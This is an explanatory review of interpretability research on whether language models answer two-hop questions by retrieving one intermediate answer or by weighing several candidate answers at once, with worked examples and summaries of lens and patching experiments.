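# Distributional reasoning in language models: one retrieved intermediate fact or many candidates at once

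## Two-hop questions and the ways a model could answer them

A two-hop question takes two facts to answer, and the first fact supplies the subject of the second. For example, answering "Where was this person's father born?" takes knowing who the father is and where he was born. Neither the question nor a plain answer such as "Rome" names the father. Large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, can answer many such questions in a single word, but it is less clear how they do it. A model might identify the father and then recall his birthplace, or it might hold a direct link from the person to the city. *Distributional reasoning in LLMs* (Shalev, Feder and Goldstein, 2024) proposed a third possibility, called distributional reasoning, in which the model activates several possible intermediate answers at once and all of them shape the final one.

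Papers use different notation for the two facts. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, use the triplets (e1, r1, e2) for the first hop and (e2, r2, e3) for the second, as in (Superstition, singer, Stevie Wonder) and (Stevie Wonder, mother, Lula). They call e2, here Stevie Wonder, the bridge entity. Each relation acts like a function, so the whole question can be written as r2(r1(e1)) = e3. Shalev and colleagues use Subject, Q1, A1, Q2 and A2, where Q1 and Q2 are the two questions and A1 and A2 are their answers. Below, A1 is the intermediate answer (the father) and A2 is the final answer (the city). A rival candidate is any possible intermediate answer other than the most strongly activated one.

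When a model writes out its steps, the father's name appears in the text, and the model can use it like any other text to predict what comes next. The dispute concerns questions that the model answers at once. Shalev and colleagues reworded their prompts so that the very next word had to be the answer. One prompt is a request for the first letter of the name of the color of a common banana, followed by "The first letter is". The model has no room to write "yellow" first, so any intermediate step has to happen inside the model, in one pass.

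A model that knows both facts separately can still get the two-hop question wrong. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorted 1,330 two-hop questions by how Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, answered them. The model got the full question and both single facts right in 609 cases. In another 420, it got both single facts right but the full question wrong.

### What happens in one pass

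A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has a position in the row. At every position the model holds a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it up through a stack of layers (Llama 2 13B has 40 of them). The vector at one position after one layer is a hidden state. Each layer changes it by addition:

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

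Here *i* is the position and *ℓ* the layer. The term *a* comes from attention, the only part of the model that moves information between positions, always from earlier tokens to later ones. The term *m* comes from a feed-forward block, usually called an MLP, which processes each position separately. Many researchers treat MLPs as a store of facts.

This layout limits where each hop can happen. In the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the model cannot identify the performer before it reads "Imagine", and it must produce the spouse's name at "is". *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) therefore focuses mainly on those two positions, the last token of the first hop and the last token of the prompt. Depth is also a constraint. If the performer's name first appears at layer 20, the model can no longer use facts about the performer stored in the MLPs of layers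 1 to 19 during that pass.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state by its output matrix, which gives a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. A token whose logit is 0.69 higher than another's is about twice as probable, and one whose logit is 3 higher is about twenty times as probable. When a paper reports logits, two candidates can therefore look fairly close even though one has nearly all the probability.

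### Reading a hidden state and changing one

Nothing prevents a researcher from applying the output matrix to a middle layer as if it were the last one. This is the logit lens. Shalev and colleagues build their central measure on it, the activation of a word at layer *ℓ*:

$$\text{activation}_{\ell}(\text{word}) = (W x^{\ell})_t$$

*W* is the output matrix, *x* the normalised hidden state and *t* the index of the token that stands for the word, usually its first token. This measure therefore can't distinguish two candidates whose names begin with the same token. On two-hop questions, the lens can show both steps clearly. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, a 2026 paper on how models learn to combine facts, the intermediate answer already has a high probability by layer 5 at the token for the first relation. In later layers, the final answer's probability starts to rise at the token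 for the second relation.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT Neo. Even where the lens seems to work, different layers may represent the same feature in different ways, so the output matrix, which fits the last layer, may decode earlier layers incorrectly. A word's absence from the lens's predictions is therefore weak evidence that the model does not represent it. When a word does appear, this shows that the hidden state leans towards it, but not that any later layer uses that information.

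*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that has the model translate hidden states into text. Biran and colleagues apply it to two-hop questions. They run the question through the model and record the hidden state at, for example, the token "Imagine" in layer 8. They then run a different prompt, which lists names, each followed by a short description, and ends in an "x" with no description. They replace the hidden state of "x" with the recorded one and let the model continue. If it goes on to describe John Lennon, they count the hidden state as encoding John Lennon. The test is generous because they try every target layer, sample three continuations each time, and require only one hit.

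*Bridge Routing Heads* (2026), a study of multi-hop questions in several languages, still uses the method. It takes a hidden state from a Korean question about the capital of the tennis player Rod Laver's country, and the patched model generates "Australia". But Ghandeharioun and colleagues themselves point out that the layers above the patch keep computing and can add information. If the hidden state at "Imagine" held only the song, those layers might retrieve Lennon, and the reading would look the same. A Patchscopes reading therefore shows that the model can get a name from a hidden state when prompted to, but not whether it did so while answering the original question.

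For that, researchers turn to causal interventions: they change something during a run and measure how the output changes. Liu and colleagues use three runs. They first run the question normally. Then they run it with random noise added to the subject, which spoils the hidden states downstream. Finally they repeat the normal run with a single hidden state swapped for its spoiled version, and the fall in the probability of the correct answer is the effect of that hidden state:

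$$IE(i,\ell) = P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{patch}}^{(i,\ell)}$$

Yang and colleagues intervene more gently, by nudging a hidden state in the direction that most increases the lens score of the intermediate answer, Stevie Wonder. They then check whether the model's output for "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" moves closer to its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". If it does, strengthening the model's internal representation of Stevie Wonder makes it answer more as if he had been named. This comparison works even when the model is wrong about who his mother is. A causal intervention shows that the output depends on what the researcher changed, but not which part of the change affected the output, because one hidden state carries many kinds of information at once.

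Information that can be read from a model's internal features may have little effect on its answer. *ADAG* (2026), which describes a tool for mapping and labelling the internal features behind an answer, includes the question of what the capital of the state containing Dallas is. In Llama 3.1 8B, the map for this question has many weak clusters of features whose labels concern other states and their capitals. These clusters are active and visible in the map, but they hardly affect the output. Intervening on a cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" has a larger effect, leaving Austin with only 52.7 percent and giving Oklahoma 22.1 percent.

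### How a model recalls a single fact

Most explanations of how models answer two-hop questions start from the one-hop case. Later papers build on the one-hop account that Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) gave in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied GPT-2 and GPT-J, which are now old and small, on about 1,200 prompts each, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple). Using only prompts that the model completed correctly, they found three steps in how the models recall a fact.

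Information about a subject's attributes accumulates at its last token. Researchers used a lens to read the 50 most probable words at that token and counted how many also appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. In the upper layers, the share approached half. Early MLPs contribute most of this information. When the researchers switched off the MLP updates in ten consecutive early layers, the share fell by about 88 percent, while switching off attention instead reduced it by less than 30 percent.

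Meanwhile, information about the relation ("is owned by") moves to the last token of the prompt, arriving before information about the subject. Blocking attention from the last token to the words outside the subject cut the probability of the answer by 35 to 45 percent. Blocking attention to the subject's tokens cut it by up to 60 percent, but only in later layers.

Then the last token, which already encodes the relation, extracts the matching attribute from the subject. In 68.2 percent of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention update to the last token had the eventual answer as its top word. This step has to select the right attribute, which ranked on average about thousandth in the vocabulary in the subject's hidden state just before extraction.

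Later work has kept the last step but made it more complicated. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) separates each attention head's contribution to the answer into a part from the subject's tokens and a part from the relation's tokens. Some heads (the units that make up an attention layer) draw on both. In one such head, for the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the right sport ranks first in the part from the subject and second in the part from the relation.

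Many words are normally active at a subject's token, even when the model correctly recalls a single fact. For the subject Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the lens on GPT-2 shows Indonesia and Jakarta but also Thailand and Bangkok. Finding several active candidates therefore does not yet favour distributional reasoning, whose distinctive claim is about what the second hop does with them. Two-hop questions also differ in where attributes can gather. The person named in the father question has a token for this, but the father does not. Biran and colleagues start from the hypothesis that the model uses the same extraction machinery twice, once per hop. For this to work, the father's attributes have to gather at a token that belongs to someone or something else. The alternative is that the model never needs them.

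### Four strategies

Shalev and colleagues describe four ways a model might answer a two-hop question, and illustrate them with the question "What is the first letter of the word for a banana's usual color?"

The single-retrieval hypothesis is that the model reaches the final answer through one intermediate answer. It would extract the color attribute of "banana", which gives "yellow", and then use the same mechanism to extract the first letter of "yellow", *y*.

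The model could answer through **one extraction of a composite attribute**. It may have stored "first letter of the name of the color" as an attribute of bananas, in which case it extracts *y* from "banana" as it would any single fact, without using "yellow". This sounds far-fetched for bananas and letters, but not for a person and the town the family comes from, since biographies often mention the two together.

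In **loose association**, the words "banana", "color" and "letter" each have some statistical tie to *y*, and these ties add up. The model extracts no attribute, simple or composite. Such a model would probably give much the same answer to a different question made of the same words.

**A distribution of intermediate answers.** Extracting the color attribute activates yellow, brown and green to different degrees, with yellow the strongest. The model then applies "first letter" to all three at once, which activates *y*, *b* and *g* in the same order of strength, so it answers *y*.

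The composite attribute and the loose association both skip the intermediate answer, and later sections group them as direct association. The figure has no panel for an account that Liu and colleagues proposed two years later. In that account, shallow layers recall many candidates, as in distributional reasoning, but deeper layers then select among them.

These strategies are compatible, and Shalev and colleagues expect a model to use several and combine them, since training rewards whatever predicts the next word. Yang and colleagues also expect a mix, ranging from shallow matching of words that occur together to proper multi-hop reasoning. It is still unclear how much each strategy contributes, and on which questions.

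### Three possible fathers

The banana question is a poor test, because every strategy gives *y*. The accounts come apart only where the best single candidate and the candidates taken together point to different answers. Suppose the model has three candidates for the father of some person:

| Candidate father | Weight | Birthplace |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | Paris |
| B | 0.35 | Rome |
| C | 0.25 | Rome |

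A model that retrieves only the most likely candidate picks A and answers Paris. A model that uses all three candidates adds up the weights for each city. Paris gets 0.40 and Rome gets 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60, so it answers Rome, even though the most likely father was born in Paris. A model that works by direct association doesn't use the weights. It may give whichever city its training text mentions most often with the person, which could be Paris, Rome or a city where none of the three men was born.

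In the notation of Shalev and colleagues, weighing the candidates is one multiplication. They treat the activations of all possible intermediate answers as a vector and the second hop as a matrix Q2 that turns it into activations of all possible final answers. With the rows standing for Paris and Rome and the columns for A, B and C:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.40 \\ 0.35 \\ 0.25 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.40 \\ 0.60 \end{pmatrix}$$

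The matrix depends on the second question ("where was he born?"), not on the person, so the same matrix should work for anyone's father. The paper's experiments fit such matrices to logits, but the example here uses weights that add up to one to make the arithmetic easier to follow.

The answer "Rome" would not by itself prove that the model weighed the candidates, since direct association can give Rome too. Intervening on the candidates tells more. Suppose a researcher could remove one candidate from the hidden state and leave the other two in their old proportion:

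| Account | Nothing removed | A removed | B removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best candidate only | Paris | Rome | Paris |
| All candidates weighed | Rome (0.60) | Rome (1.00) | Paris (0.62) |
| Direct association | City tied to the person | No change | No change |

Removing A, the strongest candidate, changes the answer if the model retrieves only the best candidate. If the model uses all the candidates, the answer stays the same and becomes more certain. Removing B has no effect if only the best candidate counts, but it changes the answer from Rome to Paris if they all do. An experiment that changes only the leading candidate can therefore show that intermediate answers matter, but testing whether the other candidates matter requires changing one of them.

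A model could also fall between these two accounts by sharpening the weights before it uses them, so that strong candidates count for more than their share. If it cubed the three weights and rescaled them, A would have 0.52, B 0.35 and C 0.13. Paris would win narrowly, with all three fathers still contributing. Cubing is an arbitrary choice, but it shows how single retrieval can be seen as one end of a scale, where the sharpening is extreme. Distributional reasoning, which uses the weights as they are, is far from that end. A model could answer Paris every time without doing single retrieval in the strict sense, and the probability it gives to Rome would show the difference.

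### Two meanings of "distribution"

The weights in the example looked like probabilities for who the father was, with 0.40 for A. A distribution over intermediate answers can have this meaning, and if it does, weighing all the candidates is correct. If there is a 60 percent chance that the father is one of two men born in Rome, Rome is the better guess, and a model that used only A would ignore that information.

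The word can also mean that related items become active even though the model has identified the right one. Few would say that weak features for other states meant the Llama model above was unsure which state Dallas is in, and GPT-2's "Bangkok" under Sukarno need not be a competing guess about where he lived. Shalev and colleagues compare this kind of activation to what psychologists call spreading activation, in which thinking of one concept partly activates related ones. In such cases, weighing all the candidates would be a mistake. Suppose the model has identified A as the father, and B and C are active only because they are his brothers-in-law. If their weights of 0.35 and 0.25 carried into the second hop, the model would answer Rome even though it had the information it needed to answer Paris.

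So the same pattern of activations would be sensible hedging in one case and interference in the other. A lens reading doesn't show which it is, because it shows each candidate's score but not what produced it. The banana example falls between the two cases, because green and brown bananas exist but the word "common" in the question is meant to exclude them.

Shalev and colleagues have both kinds of data. Most of their questions are about the birthplaces of real celebrities, and where the model has stored the country of birth, the other 116 countries on their list are at most related items. They also ask about people they invented, so no country is right and the model can only guess. If a linear link between intermediate and final activations holds for the invented people, it might reflect only reasonable guessing. Only the celebrity questions can support the stronger claim that rival candidates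 shape the answer even when the model has stored the right country.

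## The case for one retrieved intermediate answer

On the single-retrieval account, a model answers a two-hop question with two ordinary acts of recall in sequence. While a model processes "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", its earlier layers identify the performer as John Lennon. Attention then carries this result to the last token of the prompt, where the model looks up his spouse. The second lookup needs the result of the first, so it has to happen in later layers. Biran and colleagues, who defend this account, describe a sequential pathway with a single intermediate answer. They don't argue that rival candidates are inactive. This line of work rarely discusses rivals, because the main alternative under consideration was that models skip the intermediate answer altogether.

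The account also explains why a model that has learned both facts can still get the combined question wrong. The model may identify Lennon only after the layers that store facts about him.

### Looking for each hop

Yang and colleagues tested the two hops separately on TwoHopFact, a set of prompts they built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. It has 45,595 pairs of prompts of 52 types, such as "mother of song's singer". In each pair, one prompt describes the intermediate answer ("the singer of 'Superstition'") and the other names it ("Stevie Wonder"). The researchers ran the prompts on Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

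For the first hop they defined an entity recall score, which is a logit lens reading turned into a log probability:

$$\text{EntRec}^{\ell} = \log\, \text{softmax}\big(W\,\text{LayerNorm}(x^{\ell})\big)_t$$

Here *x* is the hidden state at the last token of the description, and *t* is the first token of the name, "Stevie". A single score is hard to interpret, so the test compares scores from two prompts. If the model works out who the singer is, Stevie Wonder should score higher after "the singer of 'Superstition'" than after "the singer of 'Thriller'". A second version keeps the song and changes the relation to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". Chance is 50 percent in both versions. At the best layer, the score was higher for the right song in 71 percent of comparisons with the smallest model and 78 percent with the largest. For the right relation, the figures were 63 and 76 percent.

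For the second hop, a consistency score measures how closely the outputs for the two prompts in a pair match:

$$\text{CnstScore} = -\tfrac{1}{2}H(p_{2}, p_{1}) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p_{1}, p_{2})$$

The two *p*'s are the output distributions for the two-hop and one-hop prompts. *H* is cross-entropy, which is low when both distributions give high probability to the same tokens. The researchers changed the hidden state slightly to raise the entity recall score and checked whether consistency also rose. At the best layer, it rose in 64, 65 and 61 percent of prompts for the three models, in order of size. For a model with random weights, the figure was 50 percent.

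These percentages overstate how often the nudge truly helps. If it helps in a share *f* of prompts, and consistency is equally likely to rise or fall in the rest, then consistency rises in *f* + (1 − *f*)/2 of all prompts. On that assumption, 64 percent corresponds to a real effect in 28 percent of prompts. The test also records only the direction of the change, so a tiny effect counts as much as a large one.

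Both hops succeeded together in roughly 40 percent of prompts, against 25 percent by chance. The rate varied widely between types of prompt. According to the paper's introduction, up to 23 percent of types show latent two-hop reasoning in more than 80 percent of cases. But the results section counts a type as strong from 64 percent (0.8 × 0.8), a threshold that 12 of the 52 types reached with the largest model. Questions about the national anthem of a country identified by its president reached it at every model size. Larger models improved on the first hop but not on the second, which suggests that using the intermediate answer is harder for them than finding it.

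### Running out of layers

Later in 2024, Biran and colleagues looked for the points in the model where each answer first appears. They started from 82,020 two-hop questions and tried to filter out shortcuts. If a model gave "Yoko Ono" for "The spouse of the performer is" or for "The spouse of Imagine is", they dropped the question, because the model evidently did not need both parts of the description. They then used Patchscopes to read the hidden states at "Imagine" and at the final "is". For questions that the models answered correctly, some of the results were:

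| Model (number of layers) | Intermediate answer readable at "Imagine" | Mean first layer | Final answer readable at "is" | Mean first layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B (40) | 49% | 7.7 | 71% | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 46% | 8.9 | 74% | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 63% | 27.1 | 86% | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 75% | 5.4 | 80% | 14.1 |

Lennon appears before Ono, as the account predicts. But in about half of the correct cases for the two smaller Llama models in the table, even a generous test did not detect Lennon at "Imagine". Some results at the last token also fit the account poorly. The intermediate answer is sometimes readable there too, but in Llama 2 13B it first appears at layer 18.2 on average, after the final answer at 16.9. Both Llama 3 models show the same reversal. The averages cover different sets of questions, so they do not prove that the model finds Ono before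 Lennon in any one case. Still, a rival account later built on this kind of layer-order inversion.

The researchers invented back-patching to test whether the model fails because it has too few layers left. They run a question that the model gets wrong and record the hidden state at one position in a later layer. They then rerun the question and insert that hidden state at the same position in an earlier layer. This sends the later result through layers that the model had already passed. If those layers hold the missing facts, the answer should improve.

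Back-patching at "Imagine" produced the right answer for 32 percent (Llama 2 13B) to 66 percent (Pythia 6.9B) of the failed questions, all of which combined two facts that the model could recall separately. These figures are upper limits because the researchers tried many pairs of layers and counted a question as corrected if any pair worked. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs in which the target lies below the source, and when a model knows both facts, the right answer may already rank near the top of its predictions, so some patches could succeed by luck. However, at the last token of the prompt in Llama 2 13B, patches worked most often when they moved a hidden state from an upper layer to a low one, as expected if the second lookup came too late. The evidence on timing is more mixed, because the intermediate answer appeared later in failed questions than in correct ones for four of the six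 models, but slightly earlier for the other two.

Both studies used models that are now old, and most of their evidence came from reading hidden states. Later experiments changed the intermediate answer itself.

### Removing the intermediate answer

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*, began with the mistakes that Llama 2 7B makes when it has learned both facts. They examined 200 two-hop examples and classed 36 percent as incomplete reasoning, in which the model outputs the intermediate answer itself. Asked for the head of state of the country where the artist ORLAN is a citizen, it answers "France". In another 12 percent, the model seemed to skip the intermediate answer. For example, it gives Italy as the home country of the sport associated with Giorgio Chinaglia, an Italian footballer, although the expected answer is England.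 One would expect the first kind of mistake from a model that completes the first lookup but has too few layers left for the second.

They then removed the intermediate answer from a hidden state at the last token and measured the effect on the final answer. To do this, they took the logits computed with the lens from the hidden state, lowered those for the intermediate answer's tokens to the lowest value in the vocabulary, and left the rest unchanged. They then solved for a hidden state that would give these new logits. If the probability of the right final answer then falls, the model was using something that the change removed.

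It fell when they intervened in layers 15 to 20, in both Llama 2 7B and the smaller OpenAlpaca 3B. Removing the same number of random tokens had almost no effect at any layer. But the vocabulary has many more tokens than a hidden state has numbers, so the method can only find the closest fit to the target logits. Lowering one name's logit can therefore also shift the logits of words with similar output vectors, which may include rival candidates.

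Li and colleagues also looked for the part of the model that produces or uses the intermediate answer. They ran both the failed two-hop question and the one-hop question that names the intermediate answer, then copied the output of one attention layer or MLP at a time from the one-hop run into the two-hop run. Copying the attention output at the last token in layer 18 or 19 helped most. They then edited the attention weights there so that the two-hop question would produce the output of the one-hop question.

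One edit used a question about which country the creator of C. Auguste Dupin, a fictional French detective, came from. Before the edit, Llama 2 answered "France". Afterwards, it answered reworded versions of the question with the United States, Edgar Allan Poe's country. It also changed its answer from Paris to Baltimore when asked where Dupin's creator died, a question the edit had not used. This is good evidence for a shared first step, since learning only the country would hardly lead the model to Baltimore. Across the test set, the right answer was more probable than the model's old wrong one on 59.5 percent of edited questions before editing and 87.5 percent after. For reworded questions, the share rose from 35.7 to 52.9 percent, so many corrections did not carry over even to a new wording.

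### Swapping one answer for another

Replacing a model's intermediate answer is a more specific test than removing it. Removal can damage the output for many reasons, whereas a replacement should change the final answer to one particular alternative. The best-known example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method breaks the model's hidden activity into features, which are patterns that respond to recognizable things such as a place or a type of request. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those of another state, the answer changed to that state's capital.

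That is one question about one very well-known city. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) tests such swaps on many questions and on newer models, using a new tool called the Jacobian lens.

The logit lens ignores whatever happens between a middle layer and the last. The Jacobian lens adds an estimate of it. If a researcher changes a hidden state slightly, the change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final hidden states at that position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of these rates of change. Gurnee and colleagues computed it over a thousand ordinary texts and took the average for each layer:

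$$J_{\ell} = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right] \qquad \text{lens}(h_{\ell}) = \text{softmax}\big(W\,\text{norm}(J_{\ell}h_{\ell})\big)$$

Here *h* is the hidden state, *t* is the position of the change and *t′* is the position of its effect. If *J* is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the formula becomes the logit lens. Averaging removes what is specific to one text and shows which words a hidden state like this one generally makes the model more likely to write, now or later. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector at each layer, so researchers can change one word's strength in a hidden state. The basic lens covers only single-token words, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

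To swap two words, the researchers measure how strongly the hidden state points along each word's vector, exchange the two strengths and leave the rest of the hidden state as it was. With *V* holding the two vectors and *V*† its pseudoinverse, which recovers their strengths:

$$c = V^{\dagger}h \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

The function σ exchanges the two entries of *c*. One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. After the researchers swapped spider for ant at every position, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

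They repeated this on 50 two-hop prompts, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The answer that fits the replacement became the model's top answer in 54 percent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 percent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The swap could change the answer directly if the vector for "spider" already contains some "8". To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves, 8 for 6, and compared the two swaps in different ranges of layers. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the animals took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 percent of the model's depth, so the model seems to use the animal before it has the number.

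In another check, the researchers built the representation of the intermediate answer without the lens, by averaging hidden states over prompts that imply the same answer in different ways. They then split it into a part made up of lens vectors and a remainder. Over 90 prompts, swapping only the lens part changed the model's answer as intended in 61 percent of cases, although this part typically explains just 10 to 15 percent of the variance. Swapping the much larger remainder worked in 28 percent of cases, which fell to 6 percent when the researchers kept the swap from also changing the lens part.

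If one retrieved answer feeds whatever lookup comes next, the same swap should work for different second questions. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues used prompts that name a country outright and ask for its capital, language or continent. Swapping France for China in the same way each time changed all of these answers to match China. But across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, such swaps succeeded only 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. Countries did best and number words worst. Failures were concentrated where the original word was only weakly present in the lens, so either the model was not relying on that representation or the lens had not captured the one it used.

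### Watching the two hops form in training

Nobody outside the developer knows which facts appeared together in a commercial model's training text, so some researchers train small models from scratch on invented facts. Yao, Du and colleagues did this in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025). They trained a GPT-2-sized model on facts about 500 invented people, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert", and on questions that chain two, three or four facts. They then tested the model on chains it had not seen.

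With about 20,000 two-hop training questions, the model answered almost every new two-hop question correctly. It needed ten times as many training questions for three hops and a hundred times as many for four. The increase came mainly from the number of possible combinations of relations rather than the length of the chain. When the researchers allowed only one relation for each of the first two hops, the original 20,000 questions were enough for four hops. Teaching short chains before long ones also cut the four-hop requirement from a hundred times the original amount to five times.

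Inside the trained four-hop model, the intermediate answers form in order. Yao and colleagues replaced the hidden state at the last token with one from a question that differed in a single intermediate answer. For the first intermediate answer, this did the most damage at layer 1, for the second mainly at layers 2 and 3, and for later ones higher up. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, the number of layers *L* has to grow with the number of hops *k*:

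$$L \ge \frac{k}{8pdH}$$

Here *p* is the numerical precision in bits, *d* is the size of the hidden state and *H* is the number of attention heads per layer. The proof assumes that the attention pattern does not depend on the person in the question, and the bound holds for only some sets of relations. The bound is also very loose. For a GPT-2-sized model with 16-bit precision, the denominator is more than a million, so the formula requires far less than one layer for four hops. The intervention results are better evidence that the model works through the chain layer by layer.

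*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* examines when such a model can combine facts it has learned. The paper's eight-layer model was trained on every fact individually, but only some of the facts appeared in its two-hop training questions. The model could answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had appeared in those training questions, even if the first had not. If the second fact had not appeared in them, the model failed throughout training, although it could recall that fact perfectly on its own.

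The researchers replaced the hidden state for the intermediate answer at layer 5 with one for the same entity from an unrelated fact. Early in training, the replacement usually made the final answer wrong. It usually stopped doing so at about the same time as the model improved on new two-hop questions. By then, the representation of the intermediate answer was stable enough for the second lookup to use it regardless of which fact it came from.

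The researchers trace the failures to what the upper layers learn from single facts. When the model learns who Stevie Wonder's mother is as a single fact, the lower layers can retrieve "Lula", and the upper layers only have to pass it to the output. The upper layers therefore get no training in looking up his mother from an internal representation of Stevie Wonder. In line with this, a linear map from layer 5 predicted the final hidden state almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for two-hop questions. Further training of the upper layers on single facts, supplied as hidden states instead of words, substantially improved results on the questions that had failed, even though this training included no two-hop questions.

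Another remedy was to run the same layers twice, so that the second pass starts from the result of the first. A model built this way generalized to every kind of two-hop question in the test. Back-patching does something similar manually, by feeding a result from late layers back into early ones. Both remedies suggest that a model can fail at the second hop even when it has the right intermediate answer.

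### A leading answer or the only answer

All of these experiments track or change the correct intermediate answer. The entity recall score measures only recall of Stevie Wonder, and Biran and colleagues count a Patchscopes reading as a hit only if it gives the right name. Li and colleagues compare removing the right answer with removing random tokens, not plausible alternatives. In the Jacobian lens swaps, the replacement is a random member of the category, which may not have been a candidate at all. The results are a serious problem for the view that models always skip the intermediate answer, but they don't show that other candidates have no effect, because distributional reasoning also predicts that the strongest candidate matters most.

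A swap could distinguish the two accounts in the example of the three possible fathers, where Paris has a weight of 0.40 (A) and Rome has 0.60 (B and C together). Suppose a researcher swaps A with a fourth man, D, who had no weight and was born in Madrid. D takes on A's 0.40, so a model that uses only the best candidate answers Madrid, while a model that weighs all of them still answers Rome, by 0.60 to 0.40. But if A had started with 0.90, both models would answer Madrid after the swap. A successful swap therefore rules out weighing only when the other candidates together had enough weight to override the top one, and the published success rates don't separate such cases. Some of the failed swaps could be cases where the other candidates determined the answer, but a lens vector that misses part of the representation would also cause failures.

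Removing more words at once does not settle the question either, because it removes close rivals along with the leading candidate. Gurnee and colleagues deleted the ten strongest lens vectors at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. In the version that covered the most layers, accuracy on two-hop questions dropped almost to zero. The lens does show that rivals can be present. When Sonnet 4.5 silently counted the characters in a 40-character line, "forty" appeared together with 39, 41, 43, fifty and thirty. A typical hidden state in the middle layers had about 25 lens vectors meaningfully active, which could include several candidates.

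The most direct support for a single retrieved answer comes from a different experiment in the same paper. The researchers ended 40 sentences, such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", with a blend of two countries, made by mixing the input vectors for the two names in varying proportions. They used 16 pairs of countries. In early layers, the hidden state followed the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the layers, it was close to one country or the other and switched abruptly when the proportions crossed a threshold. Even with the most ambiguous blends, it tended to end up close to one country in each individual sentence.

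If models treat candidate fathers the same way, the leading candidate would dominate almost completely before the second hop starts, leaving little for the model to weigh. But the blend enters at the token where the country is named, and the sentences don't ask for a second fact. A father the model has to infer from another person's name never appears as an input token, so several candidates might stay active for longer.

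## The case for a distribution over intermediate answers

Shalev and colleagues studied such intermediate answers, mainly by asking for facts, such as the capital or currency, about the country where a celebrity was born. The prompt names only the celebrity, so the model has to infer the country. In the middle layers, at the last token, they found several countries active to different degrees. From these activations they could predict, with varying success, the scores of all the possible final answers. They concluded that the model carries the whole set of candidates into the second hop.

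The idea has a precedent in psychology, the theory of spreading activation that Allan Collins and Elizabeth Loftus set out in 1975. Psychologists often contrast this kind of association with step-by-step reasoning, in which a person establishes one statement and uses it to reach the next. Shalev and colleagues suggest that a language model combines the two, taking the steps in order but working on a group of associated concepts at each step. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) uses the term "distributional reasoning" in an unrelated sense, for training models to write out several possible answers.

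### One matrix for each second question

The hypothesis divides a two-hop question into two functions:

$$\vec{A1} = f_{Q1}(\text{subject}) \qquad \vec{A2} = Q_2\,\vec{A1} \qquad Q_2 \in \mathbb{R}^{c_2 \times c_1}$$

The second equation is the multiplication from the example of the three fathers, except that A1 now holds the activations of *c*₁ intermediate candidates and A2 holds those of *c*₂ final candidates. The function *f* stands for everything the model does to get from a name to a set of candidate countries. The hypothesis puts no limits on *f*, but it allows only multiplication by a fixed matrix in the second step.

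For the question about a country's telephone calling code, there are 117 candidate countries, and the model's next token is the first digit of the code, from 1 to 9. Q2 therefore has nine rows and 117 columns, or 1,053 entries. The codes of France, Spain and Italy are 33, 34 and 39, so the row for the digit 3 should have large positive entries for these countries. The score for 3 is a weighted sum of the activations of all 117 countries.

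Because the formula requires Q2 to be the same for every subject, it makes the testable prediction that a matrix fitted on some celebrities should work for others. Without that condition, the formula would hold trivially, since some matrix turns any given nonzero vector into any other vector.

### Adding logits and averaging probabilities

In the example of the three fathers, the weights for each city added up like probabilities, and Rome won by 0.60 to 0.40. But Shalev and colleagues apply their matrix to logits, which is a different operation. Suppose each father's logit is the logarithm of his weight *w*, and the matrix has the same ones and zeros as before. Softmax exponentiates the resulting scores, which turns a sum of logarithms into a product:

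$$P(\text{city } j) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\sum_i Q_{ji}\log w_i\Big) = \prod_i w_i^{\,Q_{ji}}$$

Paris has one candidate, so it scores 0.40. Rome has two, so it scores 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.0875. After rescaling, Paris has a probability of about 0.82, so the same candidates and matrix now give Paris instead of Rome.

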